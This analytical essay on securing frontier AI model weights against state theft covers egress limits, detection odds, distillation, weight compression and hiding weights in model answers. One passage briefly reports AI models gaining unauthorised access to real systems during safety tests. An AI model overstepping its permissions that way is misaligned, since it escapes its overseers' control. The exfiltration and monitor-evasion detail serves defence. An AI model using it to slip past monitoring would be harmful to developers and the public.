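Even the most advanced states run top-tier operations infrequently, according to RAND. Supporters of quick measures can therefore reply that if better security means a theft requires a top-tier operation instead of a standard one (OC4), the state has to take a rare team away from another target. The state would then drop the theft if the team had something more valuable to do, even if the weights were still worth stealing.

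In the first table, an attempt with a 0.2 chance of success and an outlay of $100 million still had an expected gain of $1.40 billion. A state with a spare team would go ahead, but a state whose only available team could gain $3 billion elsewhere would not. The second state would have attacked the same developer when the chance of success was 0.5 and the expected gain was $4.40 billion. When teams are scarce, a moderate improvement in security can therefore change a decision that it would not change otherwise.

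Public budgets give a rough idea of how many such operations a state can afford. An operation that spends $1 billion over four years uses $250 million a year. The Pentagon's 2020 budget for cyber operations could have funded about 15 of these at a time if it had paid for nothing else, though intelligence agencies have their own money. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on all its cyber operations. A single operation at RAND's upper limit would cost more than North Korea spends in a year, so quick measures might make a theft too expensive for North Korea but not for China or the United States. Headcounts are less informative. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but very few of them could run an operation of this kind.

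The reply is weaker if frontier AI is among the state's top priorities. In its 2025 threat assessment, quoted by Just Security, the US intelligence community concluded that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. If stealing weights is one of those priorities, a state short of teams would drop less important targets, such as a foreign ministry, before it dropped the AI developer.

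A government with a national AI strategy may not make stealing weights a top priority for its spy agency, because it can also pursue the strategy through its own laboratories, smuggled chips or copied model outputs. But the developers with the most valuable models have the least reason to expect the agency to save its limited resources for other targets, and they are the ones quick measures most need to protect.

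Some of the effect remains even then. At least three US companies train leading models, and they replace them often. A state with one or two top-tier teams available for AI might obtain one company's weights once, while a state that could use standard operations might take every new model from all three. The difference matters a great deal if the worry is how quickly a rival catches up, but much less if the worry is that a model could help someone do something terrible, which was Nevo's greater concern. One copy is enough for that, even if the developer has a better model a few months later.

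Rationing also weakens over time. A government that comes to see AI as more important can train more people, and AI tools may let it do the same work with fewer. The argument applies best to the next year or two, which is also when developers will have little beyond quick measures.

### Brundage's case for making theft dearer than building

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage set the more demanding goal of making a model's weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was answering people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

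Brundage takes this pessimism seriously. States can spend heavily on a single attack. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about $1 billion. When Brundage wrote, leading AI companies were at most a few months ahead of their closest competitors, so none could accept a security measure that halved its pace. Nor could they require security clearances for everyone, because many of their essential researchers are not US citizens. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter as a discouraging example from outside AI. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property, and China stole many of the designs.

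Brundage proposes protecting fewer things. Most research ideas will leak, because people can remember them and repeat them in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to confine, because the file is large and almost nobody needs direct access to it. A developer could put its most important weights in something like a deep vault, where only known kinds of traffic pass in and out at a limited rate. Brundage points to the private keys that underpin secure web traffic. They would be worth billions to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe while the whole internet relies on them. Nuclear weapons are another example, since a state that wants one is generally better off building it than stealing it.

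These comparisons show that an asset can be both heavily used and well protected, but model weights are harder to protect. A private key is a short number that a small, specialised device can hold, whereas weights have to be loaded onto large numbers of chips, often in other companies' data centres, and developers keep replacing them. A person who tries to steal a warhead also risks being shot, while a hacker working from home for a foreign government rarely risks arrest.

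The model makes Brundage's goal more precise. The average cost of a successful theft, counting failed attempts, is (C + qE)/p. If the outlay per attempt (C) is $100 million, the chance of exposure (q) is 0.1, the cost of exposure (E) is $5 billion and the chance of success (p) is 0.5, the average is $1.2 billion. Cutting the outlay to $10 million lowers this only to $1.02 billion, while keeping the original outlay and cutting the chance of success to 0.2 raises it to $3 billion. At that cost, a state that could train an equally good model just as quickly for $1 billion should train one instead of stealing it.

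China may not be able to train an equivalent model instead of stealing one. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. A state that is short of chips can't produce the same model for what the developer spent, and stolen weights would let it skip the training. Brundage observed that training runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet did, and gave this as a reason to protect the results. But the more a model costs to train, the more expensive theft has to become before building is the better deal.

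Most of the vault would consist of measures that take a long time to put in place, such as confidential computing and special hardware at both ends of every cable. Brundage also wrote that the security companies could afford on their own would not stop sophisticated states from stealing the extremely powerful systems expected soon. The essay is therefore a case for government-backed work on weight security, with restricted access and limits on outgoing data as early steps.

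Some of that work has since advanced. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could build such facilities today with proven technology. The designs require fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions would be hard to apply to a model that serves millions of customers.

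### Distillation and other alternatives to theft

A state that doesn't steal a model can still train its own, either without help or with distillation, which means copying a model's abilities from its answers. V should therefore measure only what the weights would add to the state's best alternative.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that it significantly shortened their timelines and reduced their training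 costs.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5. The general pattern is better supported, because the US companies had reported it independently. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to detect. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

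Suppose the full weights are worth $10 billion to a state, and a distilled model already gives it $6 billion of that value. Stealing the weights would then add $4 billion. With a 0.5 chance of success, spending of $100 million and the same exposure risk as before, the expected gain is $1.40 billion. If the developer stops the distillation, the value of the theft, V, returns to $10 billion and the expected gain more than triples, to $4.40 billion.

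Anthropic made the second half of this argument in its August 2026 report. According to ai.rud.is, the company expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as tighter customer checks, longer data retention and defences against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model in other ways. The distillation defences seem to have some effect. When Anthropic trained base models on protected transcripts, the training helped clearly less with coding and hacking tasks, although the results in biology were mixed. Intelligence services would particularly want hacking ability, so partly successful defences could make the weights more attractive to the most capable thieves.

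The size of the effect depends partly on who does the copying. AI companies run the distillation campaigns, and they can't mount a top-tier operation to steal the weights if their fraudulent accounts stop working. The risk to the weights rises only if the state is willing to steal for them or wants the model for itself. The agencies refer to government awareness but don't say that Beijing directs the campaigns.

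For a model already on sale, distillation is a fairly good substitute for theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a state could get some of the unrestricted use that stolen weights would give it. Anthropic said that the seven Chinese laboratories it caught had targeted its generally available models and not Mythos, its restricted line. But the US agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. According to ai.rud.is, that model has the same weights as Mythos 5, behind broader filters.

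Nobody can use customer accounts to distil a model that outsiders can't query. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. Banerjee considered this kind of model the most worth stealing, so distillation does least to reduce the incentive for theft where that incentive is strongest.

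The agencies advised US companies to detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, and share information about copying campaigns. These measures help protect released models, but a developer that succeeds with them should expect more interest in its weights and would be wise to tighten access to the weights at the same time.

A state could also steal the research ideas behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights provide a working model immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds. But the thief needs enough computing power, data and engineers to use such a method, and of these China lacks computing power most. Stolen ideas would therefore only partly replace stolen weights for China.

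## Whether slowing a theft gives defenders time to notice it

The argument that an egress limit gives defenders time to notice a theft depends on each of four claims. Model weights are large. A cap on outgoing data makes them slow to copy. The longer the copying takes, the more likely the developer's staff are to notice it. Once they notice, they can stop it before the thief has a complete file.

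### How long the copying takes

A trillion-parameter model of two terabytes takes about 5.6 hours to copy at 100 megabytes a second and 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. Some leading models are probably larger. Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026, and a file of 3.6 terabytes would take about 42 days to copy at the lower speed.

These times assume that the cap applies to the total data leaving the protected systems. A cap on each machine can look strict but do almost nothing to slow a theft. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server could send 1 megabyte a second, two terabytes would be gone in 200 seconds.

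A cap on total outgoing data has to leave room for customers' traffic. A limit of 1 megabyte a second allows about 86 gigabytes a day, but Rinberg and colleagues report that companies running models for customers often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. A service that sends 500 gigabytes a day needs an average of nearly 6 megabytes a second, and more at busy times. A thief who could use that entire allowance would have two terabytes in four days, but in practice would get only part of it, since customers would complain if their answers stopped arriving.

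Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a developer could shrink this traffic to a small size compared with the weights. The author imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed very strongly, to a tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model. A thief could then take over every outgoing message and still not get the weights out. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model. In a small experiment, compression reached less than one bit per token, but the author doubted that it would reach a tenth of a bit without further work.

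The author, who disclaimed expertise in security, estimated about a 25 per cent chance that limiting uploads would cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance that serious work on such limits would at least provide a useful line of defence. Much depends on how much text a model produces over its lifetime, which the companies know but outsiders mostly don't. Upload limits suit a developer's largest model better than a small, cheap one that answers far more requests.

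An upload limit should suit an unreleased model best, because the model sends no answers to customers and the developer could therefore set the limit much lower. These are also the models a state has most reason to steal. The main difficulty is that the developer's own researchers need to move large files for their work. A Redwood Research author suggested having them work in a building next to the data centre, with its own upload limit. That would take a long time to arrange, but a developer could set a strict limit on one internal cluster within months if its researchers accepted the inconvenience.

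### The chance of noticing a slow copy

Suppose that defenders have the same chance of noticing the theft on every day that it continues. If r is that daily rate, the probability that they notice within T days is

1 – exp(–rT)

If r = 0.05, defenders have roughly a 5 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day. With a cap of 1 megabyte a second, the copy takes 23 days and they have about a 69 per cent chance of noticing it. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, it takes 2.3 days and the chance falls to 11 per cent. At 100 megabytes a second, the chance is about 1 per cent. This value of r is illustrative, and nobody has published a measured one for an AI developer.

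Most of the benefit in this example comes from the last cut to the cap. Lowering it from 100 megabytes a second to 10 makes the theft take ten times as long but adds only 10 percentage points to the chance that defenders notice it. Lowering it from 10 to 1 adds another 58 points. A developer that installs a loose first version and plans to tighten it later, as Anthropic did in 2025, can expect little protection from it in the meantime.

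The formula also assumes that defenders find thefts through the passage of time. Some discoveries do happen that way, for example when a scheduled search turns up an intruder or an engineer wonders about an unfamiliar account. Others depend on how much data moves. If a is the daily rate of discovery from the passage of time, and b is the rate for each terabyte copied, the chance of noticing a theft of S terabytes over T days is

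1 – exp(–(aT + bS))

A cap increases T but not S, so it helps only through a. If a developer relied entirely on alarms that respond to the total amount of data, slowing the thief down would not make discovery more likely. Developers therefore need to combine an egress limit with decoy files, people who investigate oddities, and regular searches for intruders. A thief can also avoid alarms that respond to speed by staying below the speed that triggers them. Rinberg and colleagues describe the thief as choosing between copying quickly, which risks discovery, and copying slowly enough to look normal.

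Copying the weights very slowly can make them less valuable to the thief, even if nobody notices the theft. Rinberg and colleagues studied a thief who hides the weights in a model's ordinary answers, and estimated that checking those answers could stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. If algorithms keep improving at the pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, the computing a rival needs to match the model would fall by more than 40 per cent in that time.

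Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) concluded in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that checking a model's answers can restrict such a leak but can't eliminate it, since a model has to send answers to someone. Some of the slowest leaks in their tests went unnoticed. They thought leaks at those rates might be too slow for stealing a whole model, though still fast enough for small secrets such as passwords. Both teams tested openly available models much smaller than the leading ones.

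### What dwell times suggest about r

The nearest thing to a measurement of r comes from companies that investigate break-ins. They record dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

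If the daily chance of discovery, r, were constant, a median discovery time of 14 days would mean an r of about 0.05, and a median of 122 days an r of about 0.0057. The illustrative figure above is therefore about right for a typical intrusion. If the intruder is a spy, the developer's chance of noticing a 23-day copy falls from 69 per cent to 12 per cent. To have an even chance of noticing a spy, the developer would have to make the copying last 122 days, which means a cap of about 16 gigabytes a day.

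The overall median is a poor guide to weight theft because it includes criminals who tell their victims about the attack, which a spy has no reason to do. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, the attackers themselves told the victim 44 per cent of the time.

Even the espionage figure probably makes defenders look better at detection than they are. It covers only discovered intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so it leaves out other firms' cases and intrusions nobody has found. Top-tier state operations are probably overrepresented among the missing cases because few of them ever become public, according to RAND's experts.

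In Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders continued access, the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered the intruder, they could no longer see how it had got in. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that espionage groups deliberately choose routers and remote-access devices, which usually can't run the detection software that companies install on laptops and servers. A developer that watches its servers closely could still miss an intruder on these devices.

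Dwell time also differs from copying time because it starts when the intruder enters. An intruder who does little for months is harder to notice than one who is moving terabytes, so r could be much higher than 0.0057 during the copying itself. But a patient intruder can spend those months learning what the developer monitors, and start copying only when they expect to go unnoticed.

If a spy typically spends about four months inside a network, a cap that adds 23 days lengthens the time defenders have to notice the spy by less than a fifth. The cap would have to help mainly by making the copying conspicuous enough for the developer to detect an intrusion it had missed for months.

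A developer may also learn of an intrusion from someone else. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In another 34 per cent an outside party told them, and in the remaining 14 per cent the attackers did. A government agency that follows foreign intelligence services might well spot a theft that the developer's own alerts had missed, but its warning would have to arrive before the copying finished.

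### When the file gets smaller

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink weights 10 to 100 times more than standard practice suggests. The table applies tenfold and hundredfold reductions to the two-terabyte file, with transfers capped at 1 megabyte a second.

| Size of the file | Copying time | Chance of noticing at r = 0.05 | Chance of noticing at r = 0.0057 |
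|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 23 days | 69% | 12% |
| 200 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 11% | 1.3% |
| 20 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A hundredfold reduction cancels the benefit of tightening the cap from 100 megabytes a second to 1. The developer would need a cap of 10 kilobytes a second, or less than a gigabyte a day, to make the copying last 23 days again. That might be possible for an isolated research cluster, but it would hardly be possible for a commercial service.

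The evidence is weaker for the largest reductions and the largest models. Brown and colleagues ran full tests only on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model kept nearly all of its score on a general knowledge test after a roughly fourteenfold reduction. The larger model's score fell from 70.5 per cent to 48.5 per cent after a roughly tenfold reduction, although the researchers did much less to restore that model. They saw signs that bigger models are easier to shrink, but did not test how well those models worked after the heaviest reductions. A thief would also have to do some of the shrinking on the developer's machines, where staff might notice it. Still, a developer can't safely assume that a thief has to move the full two terabytes.

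In Brown and colleagues' calculation, the result depends heavily on a service's normal traffic. They considered a thief who can send weights out only by hiding them in the model's answers. Under their assumptions, copying a model the size of GPT-4 from a text-only service would take about 16 years, or about six months after a 32-fold reduction. If the service also produces images, it would take about four months, or less than four days after the same reduction. They assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day because they expected a thief to adjust its activity to stay inconspicuous. At that rate, the text-only service would have about a 17 per cent chance of noticing the six-month theft, and the service with images would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing the four-day one.

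The researchers tested three defences that alter the weights. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to shrink. If that meant a file 10 per cent larger, a theft that took 5.6 hours would take about half an hour longer. They also examined regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for one part of a model, but recovering a whole model appeared to be much harder.

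Brown and colleagues preferred the third defence, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a particular copy existed. The mark was easy to add and survived further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. It doesn't slow a theft, but it could make later exposure more likely, which matters to a government that fears sanctions. This only works if the developer can inspect the stolen weights, and an intelligence service that keeps the model for its own use can prevent that.

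They also recommended strict upload limits, which they called one of the most straightforward and effective defences. A related proposal is to separate the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that produce speech and images, so that the servers with the weights need to send out only text. This leaves less traffic in which a thief can hide stolen data, and is probably more useful than making the weights file slightly harder to compress.

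### Attackers to whom the calculation does not apply

The formula assumes that the defender sets r and the copying speed, but a state inside the developer's systems may be able to change both. If it can suppress warnings or delete records, r falls towards zero and a 23-day copy is no riskier than a short one. If it also controls the software that enforces the cap, it can raise the speed. Mandiant has seen sophisticated intruders clear system logs and disguise changes to files. It advises companies to send logs to a separate central store immediately, and to set an alarm for logs that unexpectedly stop. These quick measures force the intruder to break into a second system. They don't help if the intruder has already done so, which is why RAND wants dedicated hardware to enforce the limit at SL4.

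An insider whose job involves moving weights between clusters can steal them without tampering with anything, because the traffic looks like ordinary work. The insider may also know which transfers trigger an alert, and may even be the person who investigates it. The median of 122 days for North Korean IT workers suggests that companies can take months to notice an impostor among their employees, and most of those workers were probably less well prepared than an agent that a top-tier operation would place in an AI company.

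A thief who carries the weights out on a storage device avoids the egress limit, and Brown and colleagues explicitly left this kind of theft out of their calculation. Redwood Research's author proposed a data centre with a single entrance, thick walls and searches of everyone who leaves, and considered forcing attackers to resort to physical theft a big win. It is a big win against hackers who work from another country and have no one on the ground, but it is less reassuring against a top-tier operation, which can include people who specialise in getting into buildings.

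An intruder might also run the model on the developer's computers, without the usual monitoring, instead of taking the weights. A Redwood Research author thought this would be much less harmful than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems. The intruder would have to keep coming back, which would give defenders more chances to notice, but the size of the weights file would no longer protect the developer.

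The delay argument therefore works best against an attacker who has broken in remotely, can't switch off the alerts and has no help inside. Many standard state operations (OC4) fit that description. A top-tier operation has the time and people to avoid at least one of those restrictions, though doing so always takes extra work. That extra work may still make the cap worth having against such an operation, even if the 23-day delay never applies.

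### What happens after an alarm

Noticing a theft is useful only if enough time remains to stop it. If the developer needs D days to act after someone notices, the chance of stopping the copy in time is

1 – exp(–r(T – D))

as long as T is longer than D, and zero otherwise. With r at 0.05 and a response time of one day, the chance of stopping a 23-day copy is 67 per cent, almost the same as the chance of noticing it. For a 2.3-day copy the chance falls from 11 per cent to 6 per cent, and for a 5.6-hour copy it falls to zero. People can handle slow thefts, but only automatic controls can stop the fastest ones.

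Anthropic's record suggests that it can act quickly once it knows about a problem. It took no more than 90 minutes to cut off the contractors who had reached Mythos Preview, but by then the model had been exposed for about two weeks. In 90 minutes, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second would copy 5.4 gigabytes, which is a tiny part of a two-terabyte file but more than a quarter of the same file shrunk a hundredfold. Cancelling a key is also much easier than shutting down the servers behind a commercial product.

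Discovery was slow in another case too. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during safety tests. It said the earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The models had reached the internet through another company's misconfigured test environment, so the incidents are weak evidence of how closely Anthropic watches the servers that hold its weights. But they show that a leading developer can overlook serious activity for much longer than 23 days.

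The obvious response to a suspected theft is to block the suspicious traffic. In 2025 Anthropic said its security systems could do this when they detected unusual bandwidth use. In February 2026 it also mentioned "responsive controls" for containing incidents. The company did not say in either account when it would cut off all outgoing traffic or shut systems down, or who could give the order.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest responding gradually to alarms about hidden data in a model's answers. The developer would first reduce how much data the suspected accounts or systems can send, then isolate and examine the machines involved and talk to the users. If several alarms seemed related, it would also bring in the incident-response team. This is a research proposal, not any company's policy. Reducing the limit first makes sense because halving the speed doubles the time left to investigate,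 and most customers would barely notice.

Shutting everything down would be safer if the alarm were real, but most alarms won't be. A monitor with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day would raise three or four a year, while a real attempt to copy the weights might come once in several years or never. A company that stopped serving its customers every time would soon face pressure to ignore the monitor or switch it off. The person on duty at night may also hesitate to interrupt a product that millions use, especially if the evidence is ambiguous and senior managers are asleep.

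Developers have good reason to keep the exact triggers secret, since a thief who knew them could stay just below them. They could still publish who has the authority to cut off traffic, whether that person can act without asking the chief executive, and how long the cutoff took in the last rehearsal. Those facts would give outsiders a value for D without helping a thief much. A developer that runs its models in other companies' data centres would also need to know in advance whether the cloud provider would cut off traffic within minutes of being asked.

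Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so stopping a thief at 90 per cent could still prevent most of the harm. But the developer may not know whether it interrupted the theft or discovered it after the thief had finished. Mandiant reports that when intruders have destroyed the logs, investigators often can't reconstruct what left the network, and companies have to assume the worst.

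## Whether closing the easy routes forces noisier attacks

The chance of noticing a theft depends partly on how much noise the thief makes, meaning traces such as alerts, unusual log-ins, odd traffic or approaches to employees. Supporters of quick measures argue that closing the easy routes makes attacks noisier. A state that can't use stolen passwords or unpatched systems has to turn to zero-days, attacks through suppliers, recruited employees or physical access. These methods either leave more traces or lose the state more if they are discovered.

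Whether closing the easy routes forces a noisier attack depends on the route the attacker takes instead. An intelligence officer who wants to recruit an engineer may have to approach several people, and any of them can report it. A zero-day may leave no more traces than a stolen password, but the attacker loses more if it is discovered.

Sceptics reply that elite services respond to better defences by becoming quieter. These services attack fewer targets, use a network's own administrative tools instead of malicious software, and hide on equipment that nobody monitors. In the earlier invented example, the stolen log-in had the lowest chance of exposing the state, at 5 per cent, so closing that route could only make exposure more likely. If the state also had a zero-day for an unmonitored router, and using it carried a 2 per cent chance of exposure, closing the log-in route could push the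 state towards this quieter attack.

### Advice from the NSA's chief hacker

Rob Joyce ran Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), from 2013. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), he told a security conference which defences most frustrate hackers like his staff. He divided an intrusion into six stages: reconnaissance, first entry, securing lasting access, installing tools, moving to other systems, and collecting and removing the data (The Register, *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network*, 2016). A defender who misses the entry therefore has several more chances to detect the intrusion.

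Joyce recommended ordinary measures. According to Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, he advised companies to limit powerful accounts to people who need them, divide their networks, install patches, allow only approved programs, and remove passwords written into software. He also recommended a separate device that records network traffic and an administrator who reads the logs. An intruder who controls the company's servers can't easily alter records kept on such a device. A developer could put most of these measures in place within months.

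He also said that states rarely need zero-days against large corporate networks, because other routes are "easier, less risky, and more productive". This supports the first step of the noise argument. If the NSA preferred easy routes because they carried less risk, it must accept more risk or give up when a target closes them.

Other parts of the talk favour the sceptics. Joyce said that if a network passes 97 tests and fails three obscure ones, a state will exploit those three weaknesses. His staff would wait for an opening that lasted only a weekend, such as remote access for a supplier making repairs. They often knew a network better than the people who had built it. Quick measures leave exceptions that a patient attacker looks for.

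In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, the security writer Bruce Schneier thought the most important question was why the NSA had put Joyce on stage. The agency also helps defend American networks, which gives it a good reason to offer honest advice, but it had an interest in making its stock of zero-days sound small. Joyce was describing large corporate networks in general. A small group of closely watched servers should have fewer overlooked weaknesses, so a state might need zero-days against them more often.

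Joyce's advice on zero-days is also dated. After he retired, he discussed a series of attacks on internet-facing security appliances at a conference session reported by Duo, a security company. He described "zero day piled on zero day" in some of the attacks and expected both states and ransomware gangs to concentrate on such devices. Mandiant found that companies usually can't run detection software on them.

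### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds campaign of 2020 used a route that careful patching doesn't close. The US Government Accountability Office dates the break-in at SolarWinds, a Texas software company, to September 2019. The Russian intruders hid code in updates to the company's network management program, so customers who updated promptly let them in. Customers began installing those updates in spring 2020. The code could stay inactive for up to two weeks, and its traffic imitated the program's own.

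FireEye, a security company that then owned Mandiant, was one of those customers. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2021 how his staff had found the intrusion. FireEye's two-step log-in required a password and a code from the employee's phone. A member of the security team noticed that one employee had two phones registered, asked about the second, and learned that the employee had not registered it.

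By then the intruders had taken the tools that FireEye used to test its clients' defences. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December 2020 and the SolarWinds connection five days later, about nine months after the first tainted updates went out. The victims included nine federal agencies. The Justice Department said the intruders might have had access to around 3 per cent of its Microsoft email accounts.

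This shows how a quick measure can create noise. Two-step log-in didn't keep the intruders out, but it forced them to register a phone to use a stolen account, which left a record. They had entered almost silently through a supplier and became conspicuous later, when they tried to pose as an ordinary employee.

But the alarm worked at a company full of professional investigators, after failing at thousands of others. *WIRED* reported in 2023 that in May 2020 the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from a server running SolarWinds software, six months before anyone understood the attack. The department brought in outside experts, including Mandiant, but none of them recognised the wider campaign.

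### The 2023 theft of government email

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest official account of a state intrusion into a major technology company. Joyce, who had moved from attack to defence, served on the board, as he recalled in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

The intruders were Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to the Chinese state. They had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to create proof that a user has logged in. The key let them forge that proof for personal accounts, and a flaw unknown to Microsoft made the forgeries work on business and government accounts too. They could therefore open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service without a password. Better log-in security at the victims would not have helped, because the forged proof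 let the intruders skip the log-in.

The State Department detected the intruders because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox. Its security staff had three years' experience of suspicious mailbox activity and had written their own alerts for this log. They noticed anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the next day one of their rules produced several alerts. That rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but they investigated and called Microsoft. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same log, and the board heard that few organisations that had it studied it in detail.

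The intruders had set up the first known equipment for the operation on 15 May, a month before the alert. State told the FBI that they had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, which suggests that its own monitoring detected them within a couple of days. But they entered six more State accounts between 21 June and 24 June, when Microsoft invalidated the key. They had access to some government mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from State alone.

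CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later re-enacted the email theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the premium log. So even a very strong attack left a trace that an existing product could record. Customers who lacked the log had no practical way to know that the same intruder was in their mailboxes.

The case fits the noise argument less well in another respect. Almost immediately after Microsoft invalidated the key, Storm-0558 tried to get back in by phishing, or tricking people into giving up access. Phishing is a common method, and it is noisy because any recipient may report it. The group turned to it only after losing a rare and quiet method. A state that already has such a method may never try the easy routes that a developer has closed.

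The theft of the key resembles a theft of weights more closely than the reading of email does, and nobody noticed it. Microsoft examined 46 theories, from a rogue employee to a secret quantum computer, and nine months after the discovery it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Weights are far larger than a key, so stealing them would probably leave more traces. But Microsoft has far more security staff than any AI developer, and it learned of the loss only because a customer saw someone using credentials the thieves had made with the key.

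### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two other Chinese operations stayed hidden for much longer. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies reported that a group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group entered through flaws, some known and some not, in internet-facing routers, firewalls and remote-access devices. It then used stolen administrator passwords and tools built into the victims' computers, which made much of its activity look like routine maintenance. It also deleted selected log entries.

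Microsoft had published an account of Volt Typhoon in May 2023, but individual victims often needed someone else to tell them they had been breached. A small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, first learned of its breach when the FBI called in November 2023. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, found that the intruders had been there for more than 300 days and had sought information about the utility's operating procedures and the layout of its grid. US officials believe that Volt Typhoon's main purpose was to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict, not to steal information.

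Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said the group had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. In an August 2025 advisory, American and allied agencies traced the activity back to at least 2021. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said her staff had spotted the group on government networks before anyone connected it with the break-ins at the telephone companies, and that this had helped investigators find servers the group was renting.

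These cases, which sceptics can cite as proof that states hide for years, are weak evidence that states do so despite good defences. The agencies wrote in August 2025 that the Salt Typhoon intruders had had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that nobody had yet seen them use a zero-day. In December 2024, Neuberger, who was handling the government's response at the time, said that a single administrator account at one company had access to more than 100,000 routers. Following Joyce's 2016 list would have removed several of these advantages. Because the victims had left the easy routes open, their experience can't show what the same groups would do against a developer that had closed them.

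A state has no reason to use its best methods while easier ones work, so Salt Typhoon's reliance on old flaws doesn't show that the group lacked better methods.

Neither case closely matches weight theft. Volt Typhoon mostly needed to keep its access, and an intruder who moves little data is harder to notice. Salt Typhoon took large amounts of data, but from companies that routinely carry huge volumes of traffic. Terabytes of outgoing data should be easier to spot at a developer with a tight egress limit.

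### The operations nobody has found

All four operations are on record because someone discovered them, so the record is a poor guide to how often cheap alarms work. Suppose that states carry out 100 operations, 40 noisy and 60 quiet, and that defenders discover half of the noisy ones but only 5 per cent of the quiet ones. The public would learn of 20 noisy operations and three quiet ones. Anyone studying those 23 cases would conclude that 87 per cent of state operations are noisy, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

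The same problem affects the details of a known case, the 2023 intrusion. Microsoft reviewed it using logs that it normally kept for 30 days, and the board heard that the break-in might have started earlier than the published date. The intruders' earliest and most careful steps are the most likely to have disappeared from the logs.

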